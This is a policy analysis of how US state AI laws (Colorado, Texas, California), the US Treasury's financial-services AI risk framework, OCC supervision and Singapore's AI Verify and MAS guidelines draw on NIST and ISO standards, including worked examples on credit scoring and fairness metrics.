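The Act's duties were due to start on 1 February 2026. Critics objected to its broad scope, the burden on local businesses and uncertainty about how to comply, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 regular session. A special session that August only postponed the start to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

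A bipartisan legislative committee's report recommended the changes that eventually passed, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). On 27 April 2026, a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement of the original law during litigation, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

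Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI law, on 14 May 2026. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) focuses on telling people about automated decisions. If the Denver employer's software contributes to a rejection, the employer must explain the decision and the software's role within 30 days. The applicant can correct errors in their personal data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

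Colorado's legislature removed the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the privacy group EPIC. This left little for a standard to define, because companies want to know what counts as reasonable care but an employer can understand a 30-day deadline without a standard.

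The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals the old one on the same day. On a literal reading, the safe harbour took effect on 30 June 2026 and remains in effect until the repeal. Byte Back describes the Act as replaced before it took effect. That is fair in practice, since companies have faced little risk from a law that the court had blocked and the attorney general had said he would not enforce.

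Colorado's attorney general must now supply the details companies still need by adopting rules on explanations to consumers, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027. He must give public notice, accept written comments, hold at least one hearing, and involve consumer advocates, developers, deployers and sector regulators. This gives Coloradans a clearer say over the details than they would have had over a revision of ISO/IEC 42001. A pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

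### Texas ties a NIST profile to internal reviews

Texas legislators also began with a bill on "high-risk" AI, in December 2024, but narrowed it before passing it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*. The resulting law, HB 149, took effect on 1 January 2026. It mostly bans specific uses, such as AI deliberately designed to encourage suicide or crime. It also bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent.

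Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

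The profile adapts the NIST AI RMF to systems that generate text, images and other content.

To use the last route, a company would have to show both that its own review found the violation and that it substantially complied with a framework. In *Texas 89th Legislature*, the law firm Jackson Walker treats substantial compliance with the profile as enough by itself. The clause is clumsily drafted, but Jackson Walker's reading would make the words "an internal review process" redundant. It would also protect a company that substantially complied even if a journalist had found the violation. Requiring both is the more convincing reading, though a court could disagree.

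The attorney general has almost exclusive power to enforce the law. After a complaint through his website, he can demand information about a system, including the company's metrics and the system's known limitations. If he concludes that the company broke the law, he must notify it and wait 60 days before suing, and he cannot sue if the company fixes the problem in that time and documents the fix. After that, a court decides whether the defence applies, and the company can ask for an expedited hearing. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, with daily penalties for continuing violations.

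The chapter does not define "substantially", which leaves the court and the attorney general with little guidance on the word. The law also presumes that every defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", whereas in Colorado a company had to meet conditions to get that presumption. The chapter never states a duty of reasonable care, so the presumption may be left over from the earlier bill.

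The reference to NIST probably gives companies little reason to adopt the profile, because a company that finds a violation by adversarial testing can use the defence without following any framework, and every company gets 60 days to fix a problem. The defence also fits the discrimination ban badly, because the ban covers only intentional discrimination. If the Denver employer moved to Dallas and found that its software accidentally rejected too many older applicants, it would not have broken this law and would need no defence. A company can hardly discover by internal review that it had been discriminating on purpose, except perhaps where one department had hidden its intentions from the rest.

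The choice of profile is also odd, because the profile is about generative AI and HB 149, as Tech Policy Press points out, covers AI in general. A company whose software scores applicants with an ordinary statistical model would do better to rely on the main NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The law probably allows this, since it accepts any nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk and, unlike Colorado's, sets no minimum strictness for the alternative.

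### California's expert report

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on advanced AI, SB 1047, in September 2024. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to lead a report on what the state should do. The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and invited comments online (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). Twenty-four outside experts reviewed the draft, including Yoshua Bengio, who was also helping to write the EU's code of practice.

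The group received more than 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society sent the vast majority, with at least 25% each, so none of the three sent more than half. Most counts of JTC 21 suggest a less even spread, but the number of submissions does not indicate whose comments mattered. The group summarised the comments without naming who made them, and said it still disagreed with many of the criticisms.

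Some commenters thought the draft unfairly compared AI companies with tobacco and fossil fuel companies, because AI developers voluntarily publish safety reports and frameworks. Others pointed out that few organisations could evaluate AI models independently and that evaluation standards were lacking. Several doubted that the state had the expertise to regulate AI at all. Some also called for California to align its policy with the EU AI Act and international standards to avoid fragmentation.

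The final report, from 17 June 2025, warns more strongly against defining the most advanced models by computing power alone. It also adds references to regulatory harmonisation and an acknowledgement that mandatory disclosures might face free speech challenges. It clarifies that the "safe harbours" it recommends would protect outside researchers who test AI models but would not protect AI companies, so the report does not support defences like those in Colorado and Texas.

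### From the report to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, had already introduced a new one. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that his office amended it after the final report came out to "more closely align" with the report's recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as an attempt to implement the recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, about six months after the draft report.

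The report clearly influenced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). One of the bill's opening findings repeats word for word the report's principle on aligning incentives to protect consumers, draw on industry expertise and recognise leading safety practices. But the report called for "clear standards developed by policymakers" to inform what companies publish, and SB 53 contains no such standards.

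The duty applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

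The word "approaches" makes the statute's requirement weak. The Governor of California (2025) summarised the duty as describing how the company "has incorporated" these standards, which assumes that it has. But a developer could arguably comply with the statute's wording by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and found it unsuitable for frontier models.

A developer must comply with its own framework, so making a specific promise there makes its duty stricter. If it writes that its risk assessments follow ISO/IEC 23894 and they don't, it has broken the law. It may also have broken a separate ban on materially misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, which go up to $1 million according to the bill tracker BillTrack50 (2025). A developer that writes only that it monitors international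 standards and adopts them where appropriate runs almost no risk, so the law gives developers a reason to keep this part of the framework vague.

The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" is also rather circular. The legislature's findings describe publishing a safety framework as a best practice that the major developers had already established. A developer can therefore meet part of the duty by describing how it follows practices that it and a few competitors developed. Still, publication lets researchers and journalists compare the frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so an outsider could notice if it dropped a reference to a standard.

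New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

The table compares the three references to outside standards.

| | Colorado, 2024 | Texas, 2025 | California, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework | None by name |
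| Key words | "otherwise in compliance with" | "substantially complies with" | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" |
| What the company must show | That it found and cured the violation and complied with the standards | That its internal review found the violation and it substantially complied | That it published a framework and follows it |
| What it gains | A defence, and help in earning a presumption of reasonable care | A defence | No special protection |
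| Position in December 2026 | Repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force | In force |

### What a borrowed standard adds

A state that refers to an outside standard avoids having to write its own, which it may lack the resources to do. Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the 2026 law and assumed that it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That would cover little of the work of writing a technical standard for hiring software. NIST had already consulted widely on its framework, and a company can use the same framework in every state.

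The safe harbours also reward companies for looking for problems. An employer that tests its software for bias creates evidence that others could use against it, so it may decide that not testing is safer. A defence for companies that find a violation themselves reduces that risk, at least in cases brought by the attorney general. But legislators could have offered this protection without mentioning NIST or ISO, as those in Texas mostly did.

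Requiring compliance with the NIST framework may not add much protection for the public. One employer might stop using its software whenever older applicants' selection rate falls below 80% of younger applicants' rate. Another might decide that 50% is acceptable and record its reasons. Both could plausibly claim to follow the framework, because it sets no pass mark. The Colorado defence would have protected applicants by requiring the second employer to cure any unlawful discrimination, rather than by requiring it to follow the framework.

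The reference to the NIST framework could still have helped to screen out careless companies, since an employer with no written policies or testing records would have struggled to persuade anyone that it followed the framework. It was much less suited to deciding whether a careful company had done enough.

### Laws that point to the latest version

Colorado and Texas both tied legal defences to the newest edition of a NIST document. Colorado's reference to ISO/IEC 42001 gave no year, so it probably also meant the current edition. With such references, legislatures don't have to amend the law whenever a standard is updated, but NIST or an international committee can change the conditions of a state-law defence without a vote by state legislators.

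A revision could cause problems by adding material or removing it. If NIST added a demanding new practice, a company that had been complying could lose its defence immediately, because neither statute provides a transition period. The word "substantially" in the Texas statute would give companies there some leeway. If NIST removed its material on bias, a company could keep its protection under Colorado's anti-discrimination law while doing less about discrimination. Colorado's legislators might not have agreed to either change.

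The effect of revising an outside standard depends on whether companies must follow it. Texas does not require them to, so a revision can remove a defence but cannot make lawful conduct a violation. Colorado's law required deployers to have a risk programme whose reasonableness depended partly on the latest version of the NIST framework, so a revision could have changed a compulsory duty. The word "considering" limited this effect, because the programme did not have to match the framework in every respect.

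Colorado's attorney general could have limited the problem by using his powers under the 2024 Act to make rules on the risk programme and the requirements for the defence, and to designate other frameworks. A dated citation that he could update after public comment would probably have been even better, because companies would have had notice of each change and a state official would have been responsible for it.

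California's SB 53 names no standard, so a developer chooses which texts to use and can explain why it still follows an old edition. But the law itself is hard to update because its thresholds and definitions are in the statute, and a state agency can only recommend each year that the legislature change them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises this and argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results. That would turn industry's voluntary practices into minimum requirements, which SB 53 does not do.

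A federal law could also override state laws. The Trump administration has tried to pre-empt state AI laws, and Lowenstein Sandler notes that an executive order challenging them has complicated the position in Colorado. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. Pre-emption normally requires an act of Congress or a federal rule based on one, and the courts decide how far it reaches. Companies that rely on the Texas defence or publish frameworks in California therefore still have to follow those states' laws, but they cannot be sure how long the laws will last.

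## From the NIST framework to controls for US financial firms

Colorado and Texas referred to NIST's work on AI risk without adding to it, so a company that wanted the legal defence had to work out for itself what compliance meant. US financial firms have tried to settle that question for their own industry. On 19 February 2026 the US Treasury released the voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF), a profile that breaks the NIST AI RMF into 230 "control objectives" and gives examples of evidence for each.

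### Who wrote it

The Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, a public-private partnership, produced the framework. Its private half was the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body with more than 70 member organisations, including JPMorganChase, Mastercard and the American Council of Life Insurers. Its public half was a committee of 18 federal and state regulatory organisations, including the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, both halves credited the Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, as a co-author.

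KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) reports that more than 100 financial firms took part in developing the framework, from credit unions and community banks to insurers and multinational banks. It also credits NIST with a "pivotal role". KPMG helped to write the framework and sells services for applying it, so its guide is well informed but not neutral.

KPMG's list of participants does not include consumer groups. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* mentions executives, regulators and unnamed "other key stakeholders". These may have included a consumer organisation, but nothing suggests that consumers had a formal place. Consumer groups were more visible in 2024, when the Treasury asked the public about AI in finance and received 103 letters, some from consumer advocates. That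 consultation led to a general report rather than a set of controls.

### From four functions to 230 objectives

NIST divides each of its four functions into categories, and each category into subcategories. The new framework adds a "fourth tier" below these three levels, the Cyber Risk Institute explains in *Response to Consultation*, its submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. This tier consists of control objectives, sample controls and expectations about evidence. An objective describes what the firm should achieve, and a control is one way to achieve it. "Govern", which covers policies, responsibilities and culture, has 81 objectives, over a third of the total. "Map" has 47, "measure" 59 and "manage" 43.

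A firm begins with a questionnaire about its use of AI. It compares its own practice with written descriptions on six subjects, including the effect of AI on the business, reliance on outside suppliers and the sensitivity of the data. The answers place it in one of four stages:

- **Initial:** the firm does not use AI in critical functions or business decisions.
- **Minimal:** it uses AI for non-critical tasks that involve no customers and no sensitive data.
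- **Evolving:** AI drives some outcomes, but not critical business decisions.
- **Embedded:** AI works autonomously in critical functions, with sensitive data or the firm's own models.

Only 21 of the 230 objectives apply at the initial stage, while all of them apply at the embedded stage. For each objective, a reference guide offers five sample controls and four examples of evidence. KPMG warns that these examples may not satisfy a regulator or auditor, and says a firm should weigh the value of any evidence against the cost of producing it.

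The stages make the framework manageable for a firm that barely uses AI, but a stage describes the whole firm, and the danger may come from one system. Suppose a small bank's only AI is an isolated credit-scoring model bought from a supplier. The bank looks like a firm at an early stage, but the model helps to make critical decisions about customers. Calling itself "minimal" would let the bank put off controls that the model needs, while calling itself "embedded" would leave it with 230 objectives to consider for one model. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* describes the questionnaire as subjective and recommends leaning towards the later stage. That is safer for borrowers, but a small bank might not be able to afford it.

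### A credit-scoring model, from subcategory to file

Suppose a mid-sized national bank has built its own machine-learning model to score personal loan applications. The model makes many decisions without human involvement, so the bank is at the embedded stage. KPMG sets out one complete chain from the framework, and the table applies that chain to this bank.

| Level | What it covers | What the bank might do |
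|---|---|---|
| Function: Govern | A culture of risk management | Make one executive responsible for the model |
| Category GV-1 | Policies and processes for AI risk that work in practice | Adopt a policy on AI in lending |
| Subcategory GV-1.1 | Understanding, managing and documenting legal requirements | List the lending laws that affect the model |
| Control objective GV-1.1.1 | Building those requirements into policies and operations, and checking compliance as they change | Turn each legal rule into a feature of the model and a regular test |

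One law on the bank's list would be the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which lets a lender use age in a statistically sound scoring system but not count it against applicants aged 62 or over. It also entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons. A bank could arguably satisfy NIST's subcategory with a good legal memo and a named person responsible for it, but the control objective requires the bank to apply both rules in the model. Developers might block any negative score for being 62 or over and have the software produce reasons for every rejection, and compliance staff might then test a sample of decisions each quarter.

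The bank's file for an examiner could contain the list of laws, the dated policy, the latest test results, a record of any failures and the name of the manager who signed them off. An examiner could compare the date of the last test with the date of the model's last update, and would have specific grounds to object if the update came later. This improves on ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, which both leave the firm to decide what its records should show.

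The file is less helpful if the model never uses age but still rejects too many older people, perhaps because it penalises a spending pattern common among pensioners. NIST's fairness subcategory, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE 2.11* reproduces, requires the bank to evaluate bias and document the results. Like the rest of NIST's framework, it sets no pass mark, so whether a gap between age groups was acceptable would depend on lending law and the bank's own criteria.

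Firms may also struggle to meet the duty to give reasons. CRI told the Financial Stability Board that they may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model reaches a particular decision. It wants supervisors to focus on testing, monitoring and documentation instead of complete technical transparency. This is sensible for a model that flags suspicious card payments, but it works less well for loans, because a rejected applicant can't use a record of good average performance to find out what counted against them.

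### New guidance on models, and a separate framework for examiners

The framework creates no legal duties, so American Banker goes too far when it describes some of the controls as "mandating" action. ZwillGen, in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), calls the framework "soft law" and expects it to become a reference in examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations even if no regulator formally adopts it. This is plausible because examiners need some list of questions about how a bank controls its AI, and banks would prefer a list they have already worked through.

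The Treasury's support gives the framework some official standing, but the agencies that regularly examine banks are the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. When the framework came out, their main text on the subject was 2011 guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses or bad decisions from a faulty or misused model. The framework lists this guidance among its references, but the three agencies withdrew the guidance two months later, on 17 April 2026.

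The replacement guidance, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), still covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models, including those they buy. But the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They also left out generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly. In April the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. It had already told community banks in 2025 that its model risk guidance did not oblige them to validate models every year.

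The April bulletin does not mention the FS AI RMF, although regulators had helped produce it weeks before. The bulletin says a request for information on banks' use of AI will follow. In the meantime, examiners kept questioning banks. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were having banks map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas, and were judging the answers under existing rules.

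On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners their own document, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. It has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The headings do not follow NIST's four functions, so a bank that has organised its records by the FS AI RMF may have to rearrange them for an examiner. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the document. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds that departing from it does not by itself justify a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding of a problem that the bank must correct.

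The OCC's approach avoids the problem with stages. Its four illustrative tiers classify each use of AI by the possible harm and the system's autonomy. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists real-time credit decisions among the uses likely to get closer attention. A small bank with one lending agent could therefore expect questions about that agent, even if it used little AI elsewhere. An older statistical model at the same bank would probably get fewer questions, because the OCC's document is aimed at generative and agentic systems, as Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out.

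Examiners may also see less of the evidence than NIST intended. Since January 2026, the OCC has not required them to assess fair-lending risk at community banks on a fixed schedule, according to Mondaq's *OCC Announces Guidance Reducing Compliance Scope For Community Banks*. The agencies have also lost experienced staff, and Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* describes a proposal by the OCC and the FDIC to raise the threshold for formal findings. A community bank could keep excellent records on its credit model for years before anyone from the government reviewed them.

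### Small banks and their suppliers

The Treasury said it wanted the project to help small and mid-sized institutions in particular. The U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* reports that respondents to the department's 2024 consultation had pointed to smaller firms' lack of resources and dependence on outside providers. The 21 objectives for beginners are a fair response, but small banks do not always stay at that stage. The American Bankers Association offered the Financial Stability Board case studies from community banks, many with under $1 billion in assets, that included AI agents for checking borrowers' income and other parts of loan review. If such a bank reached the embedded stage and spent just one working day on each of that stage's objectives, the first pass would take one employee about a year.

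Much of the information would have to come from suppliers. The framework's section on third parties includes due diligence on how vendors handle data, and the framework is also meant for suppliers to use. A community bank can ask the maker of its credit model which data went into it, but it has little leverage if the maker says this is a trade secret. The bank still has to tell rejected applicants why it turned them down. Suppliers can also add AI to an existing product or replace the underlying model without changing the contract, a risk that National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* draws from the OCC's document.

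Better controls at each bank would not deal with a failure that hits all of them at once. CRI acknowledged this when it told the Financial Stability Board that reliance on a few similar models is a concern for financial stability and needs coordinated oversight. It also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, software and data behind each use of AI, so that a firm could quickly check whether it relied on a component with a newly discovered fault. The list would be most useful if suppliers had to provide it, but a voluntary framework for their customers cannot ensure that.

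### Agents that change after approval

The FS AI RMF has some controls that suit agents, including defined roles for human oversight and a way to shut a system down quickly. Keeping the test evidence up to date is harder. Suppose a bank tests an agent that reads loan applications and recommends a decision. A month later, the supplier updates the model and the bank's staff rewrite the agent's instructions. The test results on file now describe a system the bank no longer runs. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC recognises this weakness in one-off validation.

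CRI favours continuous monitoring for the same reason, since a generative system can give different answers to the same input. It has also asked, but not answered, who is responsible when an agent exceeds its task and what happens when the agents of different firms interact. Regulators are interested in the first question. By October the three banking agencies were asking how banks limit, track and shut down their agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

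### A framework written largely by the firms it covers

Banks and their trade associations largely decided what a well-run bank should be able to show its examiner, and they had an interest in keeping the list of controls affordable. The list is still hard to call short, and it includes controls that a careless industry would not choose, such as a central inventory of AI systems and a shutdown mechanism. Any bias is more likely to be in the controls nobody proposed. A consumer group might have asked for a maximum gap in approval rates between age groups, or for banks to publish their test results, but banks have little reason to volunteer either.

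The industry has defended the framework mainly as practical. William Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC and a member of the oversight group, said in the Treasury's announcement that identifying and addressing the risks had enabled institutions of every size to use AI for their clients' benefit. CRI's chief executive, Josh Magri, said in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* that the framework stays close to NIST's standards and works for community banks as well as multinationals. The industry could add that regulators took part in the work and that NIST had consulted openly on the original framework.

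These answers are good on technical matters, such as how to keep an inventory, but weaker on how much unfairness a lender may tolerate. The regulators' involvement helps, but they also have to judge banks that follow the framework, and may find it awkward to criticise a text they helped write.

The framework's authorship is less troubling than it would be in Colorado's old law, because a bank gains no defence or presumption by following the framework. That could change if examiners came to treat it as the normal way to run AI in a bank, since it would then have some of the force of a rule without the public comment that a federal rule normally requires. The request for information that the agencies promised in April would let consumer groups comment before that happens.

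## Singapore matches its own framework to foreign and international standards

US financial firms added 230 control objectives to NIST's framework. Singapore already had its own framework, AI Verify, so it published tables that match AI Verify's contents to NIST's and ISO's. The tables are meant to let a company do most of the paperwork once and use it in several countries. AI Verify is voluntary, but banks and insurers face firmer demands because the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on AI risk in October 2026.

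### AI Verify and the companies behind it

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for Singapore's digital industries, released a trial version of AI Verify in 2022. A company using this testing framework provides documents to show how it builds and runs an AI system, under 11 principles such as transparency, fairness and human oversight. A software toolkit tests the model itself, for example by measuring whether its error rates differ between men and women. The company gets a report it can show customers. IMDA sets no pass mark, so a report can be complete even if it records that a loan model makes far more mistakes about older applicants.

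More than 50 companies took an interest in the trial, according to iTnews Asia's *IMDA sets up AI Verify Foundation*. In 2023 IMDA created the foundation to develop the tools as open-source software. Seven "premier" members were to guide its strategy and the plans for AI Verify. They were IMDA, IBM, IBM's subsidiary Red Hat, Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company set up by Singapore's state investor Temasek.

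The membership has since grown. Resaro, which sells AI testing, described itself to TechNode Global as a premier member. Ordinary members quoted in AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say* include a Philippine trade association and a vendor of AI safety software. Firms like these know which tests are practical, but some of them also earn more if customers expect testing.

The companies advise, but the government makes the final decisions. *About the Foundation* describes the AI Verify Foundation as a wholly owned, not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA. This is almost the reverse of JTC 21, where the European Commission only observes the drafting.

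### Following one requirement through the crosswalks

IMDA and NIST published their first crosswalk in October 2023, as part of a trade partnership between their governments. In its announcement, IMDA (2023) said that the two frameworks "are aligned". Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the crosswalk as a guide to how adopting one framework can help a company meet the criteria of the other.

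A crosswalk matches each provision of one text to provisions in another that deal with the same subject. NIST's "Govern 1", for example, calls for policies and practices for managing AI risk to be in place, transparent and effective. The table in NIST (2023) matches it to 17 entries in AI Verify under nine headings, including three on fairness and one on data governance. A company that has completed those 17 entries has a good start on Govern 1. But the table gives only the entries' numbers, so the company has to work out which part of Govern 1 each entry supports and whether anything is missing.

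Singapore has also mapped AI Verify directly to ISO/IEC 42001. The tables on NIST's website that link NIST's framework to ISO's texts show the gaps more clearly, because they break Govern 1 into smaller parts. NIST matches these parts to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 without grading the matches, but they can be graded roughly from the wording. The last row comes from a different table, which covers the risk guidance ISO/IEC 23894.

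| Provision | Listed counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.5: review risk management periodically | ISO/IEC 42001, clauses 8.2 to 8.4: assess and treat risks, and assess impacts | Full, or close to it, since the ISO clauses also require repeated assessments |
| Govern 1.6: keep an inventory of AI systems | ISO/IEC 42001, B.4.2 to B.4.6: document data, tools, computing and staff | Partial, since these list what a system uses and not which systems exist |
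| Govern 1.7: retire systems safely | ISO/IEC 42001, B.6.2.6: operation and monitoring | Partial at most, since this is about running a system |
| ISO/IEC 23894, clause 6.2: communicate and consult | None in the NIST AI RMF | None |

The third row shows the danger of chaining tables together. Although each link is defensible on its own, a company that goes from AI Verify to NIST and then from NIST to ISO could conclude that its plan for switching off an old credit model satisfies an ISO clause about keeping the model running.

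The last row is debatable. The table that NIST posts for ISO/IEC 23894, supplied by the American standards committee INCITS/AI, lists the clause on communication and consultation as not mapping to the NIST framework. Yet NIST's "Govern 5" is about engaging with people outside the team that built the system, and another compiler might well have called that a partial match. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, NIST staff check submissions before posting them, including whether they reflect the contents of the AI RMF. These checks help with accuracy but leave room for judgement about what counts as a match.

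A second crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST, from May 2025, covers generative AI. The two texts it compares have different purposes (NIST, 2025), so a company can follow either one well without having followed the other. NIST's generative AI profile suggests actions for managing risk, and its definition of "risk" includes benefits as well as harms, much like the ISO definition that the EU found unsuitable. AI Verify aims to make companies more transparent about their systems through standardised tests and better internal processes.

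### Two fairness tests with opposite results

Even if every clause matched, test results would not be interchangeable, because two companies can test the same model under the same heading and measure different things.

Suppose a recruitment tool screens 1,000 younger and 1,000 older applicants for a job that requires a certificate. Of the younger applicants, 600 have the certificate, as do 400 of the older ones. The tool makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, shortlisting 80% of those with the certificate and 5% of those without.

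- Younger applicants: 480 + 20 = 500 shortlisted, or 50%.
- Older applicants: 320 + 30 = 350 shortlisted, or 35%.

Comparing error rates shows no difference between the groups, but comparing selection rates gives 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7, which fails the four-fifths rule that US agencies use. Both are reasonable tests of fairness, and a crosswalk would list them under the same heading. An employer with a clean report based on error rates could therefore open an office in Chicago and find that the report lacks the selection-rate comparison an American investigator would ask for first.

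The results can also differ because of the data, the model version or how the company uses the model's output. To make results comparable, the two countries would have to agree on the measure, the test data and the acceptable result. This is much harder than agreeing on which clauses deal with fairness.

### Outside testers, and guidance for AI agents

In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how to test generative AI in real use. It paired organisations that had deployed such systems with specialist testing firms, more than a dozen of each. Testing an application in use differs from testing the model inside it, because a model that scores well on general medical questions, for example, may still leave an allergy out of a patient's summary.

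The main finding, according to Singapore's economic development agency, EDB, was that testers needed human experts at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. Shameek Kundu, who headed the foundation, said the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". Models have improved a great deal since then, and automated testing probably has too, but someone who knows the hospital still has to decide which omissions would be dangerous.

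This makes the crosswalk problem worse for generative AI. If experts have to design tests for each application, two companies' results will be hard to compare even within Singapore.

IMDA and the foundation put what they had learned into a starter kit for testing generative AI applications, a set of voluntary guidelines. In January 2026 IMDA added a voluntary framework for AI agents. In it, IMDA advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, and to decide which actions need a person's approval, especially those that are hard to reverse. For a recruitment agent, this might mean that a person approves each rejection before it goes out, though employers are not required to do this. The framework also covers technical controls, such as testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and what users should know about the agent they are using.

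### How voluntary principles became a supervisor's expectations

Financial firms have less freedom. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* traces the MAS guidelines to 2018, when MAS issued principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. In 2019, MAS started the Veritas initiative, which produced methods and software for assessing systems against those principles. Project MindForge, an industry project led by MAS, began work on generative AI in 2023. According to Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025), MAS reviewed key banks' use of AI in 2024 and based its draft guidelines on that review and on discussions with firms.

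The consultation ran from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 and was open to anyone. Industry associations from outside Singapore commented, including ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms in Asia, and the Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents US investment funds. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes the draft as less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but still likely to require major compliance work.

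On 20 March 2026, before MAS had settled the final text, the MindForge consortium published a toolkit to help firms apply it. According to The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (2026), the consortium had 24 members, including the banks DBS, OCBC and UOB, the insurer Prudential and the asset manager BlackRock. The toolkit includes a 173-page operational handbook and a set of case studies. In one, DBS describes how it tracks all its AI models in a central repository. A handbook like this tends to become the norm, so these firms have probably influenced what MAS examiners will regard as good practice.

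MAS issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The table compares the main points of the draft, as Mondaq describes them, with the final version, as reported in The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) and The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026).

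| Subject | Draft, November 2025 | Final, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | 12 months | 12 months for oversight, inventories and risk assessments, and 24 months for testing, monitoring and other controls |
| Oversight | Dedicated oversight across departments where the firm's AI risk is material | Existing structures, if adequate, with no need for a special AI committee |
| When basic policies are enough | When AI is not an integrated part of the firm's business processes | When poor performance by the AI is unlikely to do material harm |

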